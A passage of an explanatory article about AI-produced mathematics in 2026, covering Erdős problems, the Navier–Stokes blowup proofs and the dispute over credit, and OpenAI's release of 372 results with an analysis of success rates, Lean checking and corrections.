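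Litt called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself, not just as a sign of things to come. He told Scientific American that the model "got lucky" in finding a problem where experts had tried and missed something, but he guessed that such problems are not that rare. If so, having models try whole lists of problems is a sensible way to find them.

Wood made the stronger claim that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. This is plausible but hard to test, and nobody would have had a reason to assemble that group before the model produced its answer. Wood also pointed out that the announcement does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI did not say how many problems were in its collection or how many the model failed on. It later measured how often its models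 solved this one problem with different amounts of computing, but that cannot give a success rate for the collection.

Bloom, who had put the problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems a month earlier, gave a qualified yes to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about geometry. He said the proof showed how much number theory can do in such questions, but introduced none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

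Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues soon built on the idea, using related number fields to disprove the real-number version of another Erdős conjecture. It held that, for any finite set of numbers, either the pairwise sums or the pairwise products must take very many different values. The whole-number version remains open, according to Quanta Magazine.

### Liam Price and primitive sets

A few weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Liam Price had obtained a significant result with GPT-5.4 Pro, a model available to the public. Price gave it the statement of Erdős Problem 1196 and nothing else, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The problem concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another, such as $\{2,5,9,21\}$. Erdős measured the size of such a set $A$ by the sum

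$$f(A)=\sum_{a\in A}\frac{1}{a\log a}.$$

In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if all the numbers in $A$ are large, this sum is at most slightly above 1. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, had proved a bound of about 1.399.

Price said he could not judge whether the model's proof was right. Kevin Barreto helped him find mathematicians who could. Lichtman called it a "Book Proof", meaning a proof so elegant that Erdős imagined God had written it in a book.

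The experts drew from it the idea of a random walk through the whole numbers, in which each number divides the one before. From 12, the walk can go to 6, 4 or 3. It divides by 2 with probability $\log2/\log12$, or 28%, by 4 with the same probability, and by 3 with probability $\log3/\log12$, or 44%. The probabilities add up to 100% because $12=2\times2\times3$, and the same rule works for every number above 1.

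A walk of this kind can visit a primitive set at most once, since one of any two numbers it visits divides the other. The probabilities that it visits each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. With a suitable starting point and direction, the walk visits each large number $a$ with probability about $1/(a\log a)$, so the sum $f(A)$ can be only slightly greater than 1, as the conjecture predicted.

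In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Alexeev, Barreto, Price, Lichtman, Tao and three colleagues (2026) turned this into a general method. They used it to prove a second conjecture from 1966 and a corrected form of one that specialists had long regarded as unifying the field. They also used it to shorten Lichtman's proof of a third conjecture. They note that mathematicians seem to have overlooked the method since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935.

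Price's part was to choose a good problem and seek out people who could judge the answer. No expert guided the model, but without experts to judge it, the proof could easily have ended up among the AI submissions on Bloom's site that nobody will vouch for. OpenAI had mathematicians on its staff and could ask nine more to read its proof, whereas Price and Barreto had to find willing readers themselves.

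### Ten results on August 1

OpenAI next released ten results at once, from an internal version of a model it called Astra. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported the model's public launch as GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the results as a selection, each of which settled or substantially advanced a long-standing problem. Their subjects ranged from the densest packing of spheres in high dimensions to the difficulty of lattice problems related to post-quantum cryptography.

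One of them settled Erdős Problem 183. Suppose every two people in a group are linked by a line in one of $k$ colors. If the group is large enough, some three people must all be linked to each other in the same color. With two colors, six people are enough. The model proved that the number of people needed grows faster than exponentially with $k$.

People at OpenAI used the same model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof for each. OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness but did not put human names on the mathematics, arguing that this would misrepresent how the results came about. The Lean proofs let readers rely much less on OpenAI's own checks than in May, though someone still had to confirm that the Lean statements matched the problems.

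OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. As worded, that is the total for all ten problems, or about $200 each. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogged about the release, took it to mean just under $2,000 per problem. Either sum is small, but it covers only the ten solutions.

Willison asked how many other problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving them. Senén Barro, a computer scientist at the University of Santiago de Compostela, made the same objection in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*. He compared citing the figure to counting only the price of a winning lottery ticket. In FrontierMath Erdős, counting the failures raised the cost of a solution from under $300 to about $10,000. OpenAI also did not publish the prompts, so outsiders could not tell how much guidance the prompts contained.

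The ten results were harder to absorb than the unit distance proof. Wang had written in May that checking the earlier proof went smoothly because the simplified argument was only a few pages long, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. The August manuscripts filled 249 pages, according to a Forbes report excerpted by Slashdot, and covered so many fields that no single group of specialists could explain them all. Lean could check the proofs without such a group, but OpenAI asked mathematicians to study the ideas, put them in context and develop them further to find out what else they could be used to prove.

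## Navier–Stokes: ten thousand agents and a small expert team

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. The problem was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million since 2000. About 10,000 agents had worked on it at once. About 12 hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released proofs of closely related results, which they had obtained by directing AI models themselves. In November they went further than OpenAI by proving that the equations can break down even without an outside force. A dispute over credit links the two efforts and makes them harder to compare.

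### What blowup means

The unknown in the equations is the fluid's velocity $u$ at every place and time:

$$\partial_t u+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\,\Delta u+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0.$$

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as the flow carries it along. The right side contains the three things that can accelerate it: differences in the pressure $p$, friction with the surrounding fluid (viscosity, with strength $\nu$), and an outside force $f$, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Without viscosity, these become the Euler equations.

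The prize problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth, with no jumps or kinks, always stays smooth. Solving the equations numerically is a different task, which, as *Navier-Stokes in the news* points out, people have done for decades. A flow blows up, or forms a singularity, if some quantity becomes infinite after a finite time. Real fluids consist of molecules and don't blow up this way, so a blowup would be a failure of the equations as a model.

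The risk of a singularity comes from the term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$, in which the velocity multiplies its own rate of change, so a fast flow can make itself faster. A quantity that obeys $x'=x$ grows forever but is never infinite. If it obeys $x'=x^2$ and starts at 1, it equals $1/(1-t)$, which is infinite at time 1. Viscosity counteracts this growth by evening out differences in velocity. "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," the mathematician Diego Córdoba said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

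An outside force makes a blowup much easier to arrange. Any flow that blows up satisfies the equations if the force $f$ is defined as whatever is left over when the flow is substituted into them. But $f$ will usually become infinite too, meaning the force has simply pushed the fluid to infinite speed. The prize problem rules this out by requiring a smooth force. Close to the blowup, the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms are all enormous, and they must cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth remainder, or completely if there is no force.

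Proving any one of four statements settles the official problem. Versions A and B state that with no outside force every smooth flow stays smooth, either in infinite space or in a box whose opposite faces are joined. Versions C and D state that in these two settings some smooth flow breaks down under a smooth force. OpenAI proved C and D. That settled the prize problem as posed, but A and B could still have been true, because nobody had shown that a viscous flow can break down without an outside force.

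| Announced in 2026 | Team | Equations | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 7 | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Euler | Smooth |
| September 8 | OpenAI | Euler | None |
| September 8 | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | Smooth |
| November 20 | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | Euler | None |
| November 20 | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Navier–Stokes | None |

### How OpenAI organized its agents

OpenAI gave its own account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On September 1, its researchers heard rumors that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new internal model since August 28, and they ran it on all the open Millennium problems and a few others.

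The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could message only agents in their own group. Different groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove version A or B, while others tried to prove C or D.

OpenAI also gave the system some "easier" problems, including whether solutions to the Euler equations can blow up. Nearly 100 agents answered this in about 50 hours, with a proof that needs no outside force. The result surprised the staff, who decided Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and added the Euler solution to the agents' prompts. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group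 of agents and pass them to the others. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had received this kind of guidance.

The proof was finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. If the Euler problem took 50 of those hours, the agents could build on its solution for at most about the last 38. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking a Lean version.

The run involved more than one prompt. People chose the problems, decided where to put the computing power, supplied an earlier solution and had ideas carried from group to group. None of the interventions OpenAI describes required a specialist in fluid equations. However, the announcement only summarizes the prompts, so readers cannot check how much mathematics the prompts contained.

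The work on Navier–Stokes produced 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that models write). Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for the whole effort would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would then cost about $6.5 million, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. The failures are also partly known, which is unusual. OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem and solved one, but cut the other attempts short.

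In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. Its core speeds up as it shrinks, while the total energy stays finite. The manuscript is 166 pages long, according to the reference list of *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026). Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians told National Public Radio that the solution was not teaching them much, though the headline of Brumfiel's (2026) report, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, allows that this may change.

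### Waves that amplify smaller waves

Both teams drew heavily on the work of Córdoba, who works at a mathematics institute in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, now at CUNEF University. While most specialists were looking for blowups by computer simulation, from 2021 on these two built them by hand out of infinitely many layers of fluid motion. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

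Each layer is a ripple finer than the one before. The larger layers stretch and strengthen it, and it then does the same to the next. In a Mastodon post, Tao (2026) noted that this is manageable because the fine ripples barely affect the coarse ones. A mathematician can therefore treat the existing layers as a fixed background and solve a much simpler equation for the new one.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a blowup. Suppose that layer $n$ has speed $10^{-n}$ and wavelength $100^{-n}$. The speeds add up to only 0.111…, but the rate at which the velocity varies from place to place is roughly speed divided by wavelength, or $10^n$, which grows without limit. If each layer also takes a tenth as long to grow as the one before, infinitely many layers finish growing in a finite time.

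In this method, the outside force introduces each new layer at the right moment and absorbs the errors left by the simplified equations (Laín-Sanclemente, 2026, *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades*). The force for any one layer can be smooth, but the sum of infinitely many such forces may be rough. One remedy is to add tiny extra layers that cancel the roughest parts. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had a blowup for the Euler equations, but only with a rough force.

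Alpöge and Buckmaster set out to make the force smooth. Buckmaster has said the work went slowly for most of a year, while they read the literature and improved preliminary results with Claude and Codex. In mid-August 2026 the models produced a proof for the Euler equations, and Lean accepted it on August 22. Buckmaster called the first version Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". The two spent the following weeks trying to understand the proof and make it readable. They released their work sooner than planned, when they learned that OpenAI had heard of it. Buckmaster apologized for one of the three papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop".

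The team had obtained a correct theorem through expert direction, but other people could not yet learn from it. Tao learned some of the key ideas from Buckmaster by telephone, which would have been impossible if nobody had understood the proof.

### The November proofs

Removing the force takes away the tool that had introduced the layers and absorbed the errors. Everything that happens later has to follow from the fluid's initial velocity. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026), in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*, managed this for a fluid without viscosity. (Matei Coiculescu is a mathematician at New York University.)

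Their construction begins with a shear flow, in which sheets of fluid slide past each other. Near one point they add a weak wave with a much shorter wavelength. The shear strengthens and turns the wave. Once the wave is strong, it acts as a shear itself, and if it has turned to a suitable angle, it can amplify a still finer wave in the same way. Let $\varepsilon$ be the ratio of the effect that turns the wave to the effect that helps it grow. The wave then grows by a factor of at least a constant times $e^{1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, that exponential is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The flow itself rotates each wave into position, whereas Alpöge and Buckmaster's earlier Boussinesq proof, about fluid driven by differences in temperature, used an outside force to do this.

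The errors are harder to deal with, because a flow that amplifies waves also amplifies errors. Alpöge and colleagues work backward from the end, requiring each correction to leave every particle of fluid, to a first approximation, where it would have ended up without the correction. They then calculate the initial velocity that achieves this. In the resulting flow, the vorticity, which is the rate at which the fluid spins locally, becomes infinite at a single point, but the speed stays finite.

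The three mathematicians report that Anthropic's models wrote the first proof without a force, starting from the team's drafts on the Euler equations with a force and on a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity. That proof too was long and hard to read. The mathematicians then rewrote it with Claude and Codex over many revisions, picked out the key ideas, and replaced parts of the argument with their own ideas, which the models worked out in detail. The published paper also has a Lean version.

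For the Navier–Stokes equations without a force, Alpöge and Buckmaster took a different route. The first step is to find, by numerical computation, a flow that nearly solves the equations and is discretely self-similar, meaning that the same pattern keeps recurring at smaller and smaller scales. The second is to prove that an exact solution lies close to this flow. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this route one of the paths that experts expected to work.

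The equations allow such a pattern because any solution can be rescaled. If a flow is shrunk to half its size, it still solves them provided that it moves twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time. So if the first round of the pattern lasts one second and each later round is half the size of the one before, all the infinitely many rounds are over in

$$1+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\cdots=\tfrac43$$

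seconds, and the speed has doubled in every one of them. The energy in the core halves each time, since an eighth of the volume moves with four times the energy per unit of volume, and so the total remains finite.

The second stage resembles a proof that 2 has a square root near 1.41. Since $1.41^2=1.9881$ is too small and $1.42^2=2.0164$ is too large, an exact root must lie between 1.41 and 1.42, even if nobody can write down all its digits. This kind of proof is much harder for a fluid. In September, a separate group (Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar) published a promising approximate blowup for the Euler equations, found with a neural network. Tao (2026) noted at the time that a rigorous proof was still missing and might take an enormous effort.

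Buckmaster knew this area well. In July he had given a talk on turning high-precision numerical solutions into proofs of blowup, using arithmetic that keeps a guaranteed bound on every rounding error. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), reposted the abstract in September. Tao does not say in his post whether a person or a model proposed the route, so we can't conclude that Buckmaster's expertise decided it.

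Tao ranked the new results by how well people had digested them. The Euler paper came first, as a human-readable proof that its authors had written "with heavy AI assistance". The Navier–Stokes proof came second. Tao wrote that Alpöge and Buckmaster had "generated" it, also with heavy AI use. It has a Lean version, and a reader can follow its general strategy, but it still needs work to become a properly written proof. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which existed only in Lean, came last.

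### The dispute over credit

Nobody disputes that OpenAI started work after hearing rumors, or that those rumors turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster. People disagree about what other information reached OpenAI, and how.

By Buckmaster's account, he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on September 3 because rumors were spreading, and on September 6 he spoke twice with Bubeck and that mathematician. They told him that an internal model had proved blowup for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force. This alarmed him because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route, and he did not believe a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. They first said that the model had simply received the statement, but during the conversation he learned that a whole team had been involved and that the team had started with easier problems, including Euler. He and Alpöge had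 been putting their drafts into Codex throughout the project. When he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions, he got no answer. Buckmaster wrote that he was accusing nobody and did not know whether OpenAI had used their data.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and says they accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. In the same announcement, OpenAI says it cannot rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Live Science later reported a firmer statement from OpenAI that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. That period would include the August breakthrough, but not the earlier months of the project.

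The two sides also describe the September 6 conversations differently. OpenAI says it believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too, so it offered to publish at the same time and to recognize their priority in a joint announcement. Buckmaster says one proposal was for him to write up OpenAI's result without Alpöge, and that Bubeck found Alpöge's job at Anthropic inconvenient. In *No. 025* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, Torres (2026) treats this proposal as the center of the story. Readers can learn a good deal from the proposal about how the companies compete, but nothing about where the proof came from.

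The smooth force is weak evidence of a leak, because versions C and D are in the official problem and a company that assigns agents to every version will have some looking for a forced blowup. Comparing the methods is more informative. OpenAI argues that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. Alpöge and colleagues reply that before OpenAI released its Euler paper, Alpöge and Buckmaster had finished a second, unpublished proof that uses the same amplified-wave mechanism and the same reduced equations as OpenAI's. But the agents could also read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers, and the wave solutions date from 1986, so the two teams may well have arrived at the same equations from the same literature.

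Lean can't answer this question. The mathematician Olga Holtz, whom Torres quotes, wrote that a Lean check "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit". Training dates don't settle it either, because OpenAI's model was still in training while it worked on Navier–Stokes. Google's team, by contrast, could show that Aletheia had not copied van Doorn's construction because he had posted it too recently to be in the training data. An outsider would need OpenAI's training records, the agents' logs and the pair's dated drafts, none of which is public in full. On the available evidence, OpenAI knew that a rival was close to something, and therefore where effort might be worthwhile, but nobody has shown that it knew how the rival's proof worked.

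Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun made a similar complaint within days. They believe that a model absorbed their ChatGPT conversations about a problem in group theory and used them in one of OpenAI's ten August results. Torres sees a pattern, but two unproven allegations are weak evidence of one. They still give researchers a practical reason for caution. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether it is safe to use the companies' tools for unpublished discoveries at all.

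### Comparing the two efforts

Comparing OpenAI's 88 hours with the pair's year or more does not show that experts slow research down, and comparing the forced theorem with the unforced one does not show that experts prove stronger results, because the two projects differed in their resources and in the information available to them. OpenAI used an unreleased model and several million dollars. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a changing mix of models, and their total spending is unknown. In September Buckmaster described the work as a purely personal collaboration and said that he paid for his group's tools from his research funds. The November Euler paper acknowledges Anthropic's support. By then the pair could also read OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and OpenAI had begun its own work knowing that somebody had made a breakthrough.

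The Euler equations without a force allow a closer comparison, because both teams proved a blowup there by much the same mechanism. OpenAI did so first, using about 100 agents and 50 hours, so finding the proof evidently did not require close steering by a specialist. The experts' version came ten weeks later, and Tao called it human-readable. Most of what is known about the experts' contribution concerns this later stage, when they decided which ideas mattered, threw out parts of the models' argument and rewrote the rest.

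Experts had also made the most important choice, which method to pursue, before either AI effort began. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa spent years working without AI on a method that most of their colleagues ignored. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that AI tools had not suited the way he worked until recently, and that he would clearly have to adapt.

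## OpenAI's release of 372 results in October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 372 results in 722 manuscripts. They came from a run on about 4,000 problems, in which a single agent usually got a single prompt for each problem. By contrast, OpenAI had put about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier. Aletheia's earlier run on 700 Erdős problems had produced four new solutions, none of which amounted to a research paper.

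The October results cover most broad areas of mathematics as well as theoretical computer science, and some settle conjectures that specialists had spent much of their careers on. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called October 6 "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history" and wrote that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs.

### How the run worked

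OpenAI gave the problems to an unreleased model during testing, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). It is unclear how the company chose them. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions statistics on the number of problems attempted but does not explain where the problems came from. The group theorist Henry Wilton complained about this omission in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of signed comments from mathematicians.

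The results give some idea of what was on OpenAI's list. Xiaolei Wu, who also works on groups, read through that part of the release and found almost all the major open problems in the field. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) compares the release with an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems and finds 90 of them among the results. If OpenAI tried all 500, the model had some success on 18% of them, about twice its rate on OpenAI's full list. The ranking is only the opinion of AI systems, but the results did not come mainly from obscure or easy questions.

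*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. The Navier–Stokes run used more than one agent. OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. Even at 20 million tokens each, the 372 results would have used about 7 billion tokens, compared with 130 billion for Navier–Stokes.

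That average excludes failed attempts. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI paid for about 11 attempts per result, for a total of about $1,100 to $11,000. A solution in FrontierMath Erdős had cost about $10,000, counting failures.

OpenAI says that at least one of the results, the quasi-Riemann theorem, did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the theorem, a partial result toward the Riemann hypothesis, needed far more than three hours of computing.

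OpenAI disclosed the prompts for only ten results. For the other 362, outsiders cannot tell whether the prompt only stated the problem or also suggested a method. OpenAI's published prompt for the unit distance problem contained no hint, but the October prompts may have been different. The same ten results come with summaries of the model's reasoning. These summaries can omit dead ends and partly recalled sources, which a specialist would look for when judging whether an idea is new.

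### The success rate

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three on October 7, leaving 719 of the original set. With nearly two manuscripts per problem, the number of manuscripts is a poor guide to the number of discoveries. Leech and colleagues published the following shares on October 10. The numbers of results in the second, third and fourth rows are calculated from their percentages, and the last column uses OpenAI's rounded figure of 4,000 attempts.

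| | Results | Share of the 372 | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |
| Problem fully solved, by OpenAI's account | about 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Special cases solved | about 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% | 3.9% |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% | 2.0% |
| Prompt disclosed | 10 | 2.7% | 0.3% |

About 37 results are neither full solutions nor special cases. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI's description also covers "substantial progress", so these results presumably improve on existing knowledge without settling any part of the question.

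The success rate is therefore 9.3% if every result counts and 5.9% if only full solutions do, assuming the proofs are correct. Wilton objected that OpenAI had not shared its failure rates. The total of 4,000 partly addresses this objection because it lets readers calculate an overall rate, which they could not do for OpenAI's ten August results. But an overall rate gives little information about which kinds of problems the model fails to solve.

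Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. At 45%, the model would have produced 1,800 results from 4,000 problems. A success rate depends on the list of problems as much as on the model, so the lower figure does not mean that the model had become worse. For example, the model would have produced the same 372 results if 827 of the 4,000 problems were within its reach and it solved 45% of those and none of the rest.

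The August release is a more natural comparison, but the only attempt count for it is a rumor. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago who blogs as Persiflage, heard that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, which would be a success rate of 2%. In *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), he says he does not know how well informed the source was, though the number was within the range he expected. A reader replied that OpenAI was also said to have plenty of unreleased results, in which case the true rate would be higher. An increase from 2% to 9% in two months would be remarkable, but this evidence is too weak to establish it.

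### Was the release unfiltered?

More than nine in ten attempts led to nothing in the release, so OpenAI can't have published everything its model produced. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that mathematicians have called the release a "drop", a "dump" and a "carpet bombing", words that suggest otherwise.

A comparison with Aletheia supports the same conclusion. Aletheia's verifier accepted at least 22% of the wrong answers it checked. If OpenAI's model had written a wrong proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems missing from the release, and OpenAI had screened them with a checker of that quality, about 800 wrong proofs would have passed, more than twice the number of results OpenAI published. So either the model usually reported that it had failed, or the screening was much stricter than Aletheia's, or both.

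OpenAI did not, however, require a Lean proof for release. About 216 of the 372 results had no complete Lean proof on October 10, though OpenAI promised to add more as it obtained them. An independent group of mathematicians made recommendations that OpenAI drew on in deciding how to release the results, but the group did not referee them. Most of the results had therefore gone through some filtering but no refereeing.

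Leech and colleagues note that, as of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements for the 156 results with Lean proofs matched the original problems. Some statements are much easier to check than others. The Lean statement of the quasi-Riemann theorem takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so a specialist can check it quickly. A statement that needs pages of new definitions leaves much more room for mistakes.

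Contributors to the Formal Conjectures library had corrected about 4% of its statements for such mismatches, which gives a rough idea of the risk. At the same rate, about six of OpenAI's 156 Lean proofs would be of the wrong statement. The real number could be lower if OpenAI took more care with its statements than the library's volunteers do, or higher because people with no stake in the answer read the statements in a shared library.

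### Corrections in the first days

OpenAI keeps a public history file alongside the manuscripts, and the first withdrawals appeared there within a day of the release. On October 7 the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and that the other two depended on a construction from that manuscript. One of the three was about Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces called abelian varieties. These classes are a standard test case for the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium problems.

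Leech and colleagues report that 14 other proofs had needed repairs by October 10. They add that this is normal at the frontier of mathematics, and human authors do also revise their preprints. If each proof corresponds to one manuscript, the withdrawals and repairs affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, which is low for proofs that came mostly from one-prompt runs.

It is also only a lower limit on the number of faulty papers, because people can find errors only in papers they have read. Suppose experts have carefully read 30 of the 216 results without Lean proofs, and three of those have had to be withdrawn. If the 30 are typical, about 22 of the 216 are wrong. If experts have instead read 150 and three have been withdrawn, the estimate drops to about four. Nobody knows how many of OpenAI's papers experts had read by October 10.

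They had probably read very few of the results. Wilton expected that checking and understanding the proofs in group theory alone would take months. Melissa Lee, the mathematician who wrote the Information Age article, points out that referees can take years over long technical papers. People read papers on famous problems first, so any errors in a badly written paper on an obscure problem may go unnoticed for a long time.

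### Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers

The sign error was in one paper, but it invalidated three because the other two relied on it. One of the most prominent results in the release also relies on another paper, so an error there could invalidate it too.

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 mathematicians completed a proof that no algorithm can do this for every equation. The same question about fractions remained open. The 1970 theorem does not settle it, because some equations, such as $2x=1$, have a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers.

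The natural plan was to make equations about fractions express facts about whole numbers. Suppose someone found a polynomial $D(t,z)$, where $z$ stands for one or more extra unknowns, such that $D(t,z)=0$ has a solution $z$ in fractions exactly when the fraction $t$ is a whole number. To find out whether $P(x,y)=0$ has a whole-number solution, one could then ask whether

$$P(x,y)^2+D(x,z)^2+D(y,w)^2=0$$

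has a solution in fractions. Squares are never negative, so the sum is zero only if all three terms are. The last two terms force $x$ and $y$ to be whole numbers. An algorithm for fractions would then also decide the question for whole numbers, which is impossible. The plan failed because nobody could find a suitable $D$.

OpenAI's model got around this obstacle without using $D$ and concluded that no algorithm exists for fractions either. As Leech and colleagues describe, the 62-page proof uses two other new results from the release, one about rational points on elliptic curves and the other a case of the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture, which predicts when certain patterns of symmetry in number theory come from geometry. Nobody had confirmed either result by October 10. The files for the three manuscripts are dated October 6, the day of the release, and October 7, so hardly anyone can have read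 these versions before they went online.

If either supporting paper turns out to be wrong, the 62 pages may still be free of errors, but they would show only that the result about fractions follows if two unproved statements are true. Mathematicians often publish conditional theorems of this kind, which can be valuable but do not settle the question.

To see how the risk adds up, suppose each of the three papers has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that all three are correct is

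$$0.95^3\approx 0.86,$$

so the risk of a flaw somewhere in the argument rises from 5% to 14%. These numbers are invented, and independence is a generous assumption when one model wrote all three papers, since it may make the same mistake twice. (That would make it more likely that they are all right or all wrong together.)

Human mathematicians also build on each other's theorems, but others have usually had time to read, teach and reuse those theorems first. In the October release, a whole chain of papers can appear at once. Reviewers can limit the damage from errors by first checking the papers that others rely on. For example, four other papers in the release cite the quasi-Riemann theorem, which has a Lean proof. Lean fully protects a chain only if it checks every result in it. If a Lean proof assumes a supporting theorem, as one version of the unit distance proof did, the result still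 depends on that theorem being correct.

### What mathematicians made of the results

Few mathematicians doubted the importance of the best results. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers, said one proof would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal" (*‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, a New York Times report published in The Straits Times, 2026). Leech and colleagues thought at least three results were at that level. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts that he had considered the quasi-Riemann theorem "complete science fiction". In a digest of the release quoted by Leech and colleagues, Calegari called it "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined getting without the full Riemann hypothesis.

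Wu had tried one of the problems, on an infinite group called Thompson's group F, many times with ChatGPT. Wu had expected a day like this, but perhaps a year later. Wu also singled out a full solution of the Boone–Higman conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. A group is a collection of moves that can be combined and undone, like the turns of a Rubik's Cube. The basic question about a group is whether a given sequence of moves puts everything back where it started, and for some infinite groups no algorithm can answer it. The conjecture is that such an algorithm exists for a group exactly when the group fits inside a larger one that has a finite description and is simple, meaning it does not break down into smaller pieces.

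One half of this has a short proof. Given such a simple group, run two searches at the same time:

- The first looks for a way to reduce the sequence of moves to nothing, using the group's rules.
- The second adds a new rule, that the sequence equals nothing, and looks for a proof that the whole group then collapses.

If the sequence puts everything back, the first search eventually succeeds. If it doesn't, the new rule must reduce the simple group to a single element, so the second search succeeds. The open problem was the other half, which is to show that every group with an algorithm is contained in a suitable simple group. Wu noted that the simple group the model built satisfies a stronger condition than the conjecture requires.

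Gowers suggested that a machine might find a counterexample by luck. This explains less of the October release, where only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement by argument.

Aaronson listed several more results in theoretical computer science, which matter for different reasons. One proof establishes that algorithms with very little memory gain nothing from making random choices. Hardly anyone had doubted this, but a whole community had worked on proving it. Another shows that a quantum computer with the right source of yes-or-no answers can efficiently carry out any quantum operation. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked in 2007 whether this was possible, and most specialists expected that it wasn't. The result would have wider consequences if someone could also build that source efficiently.

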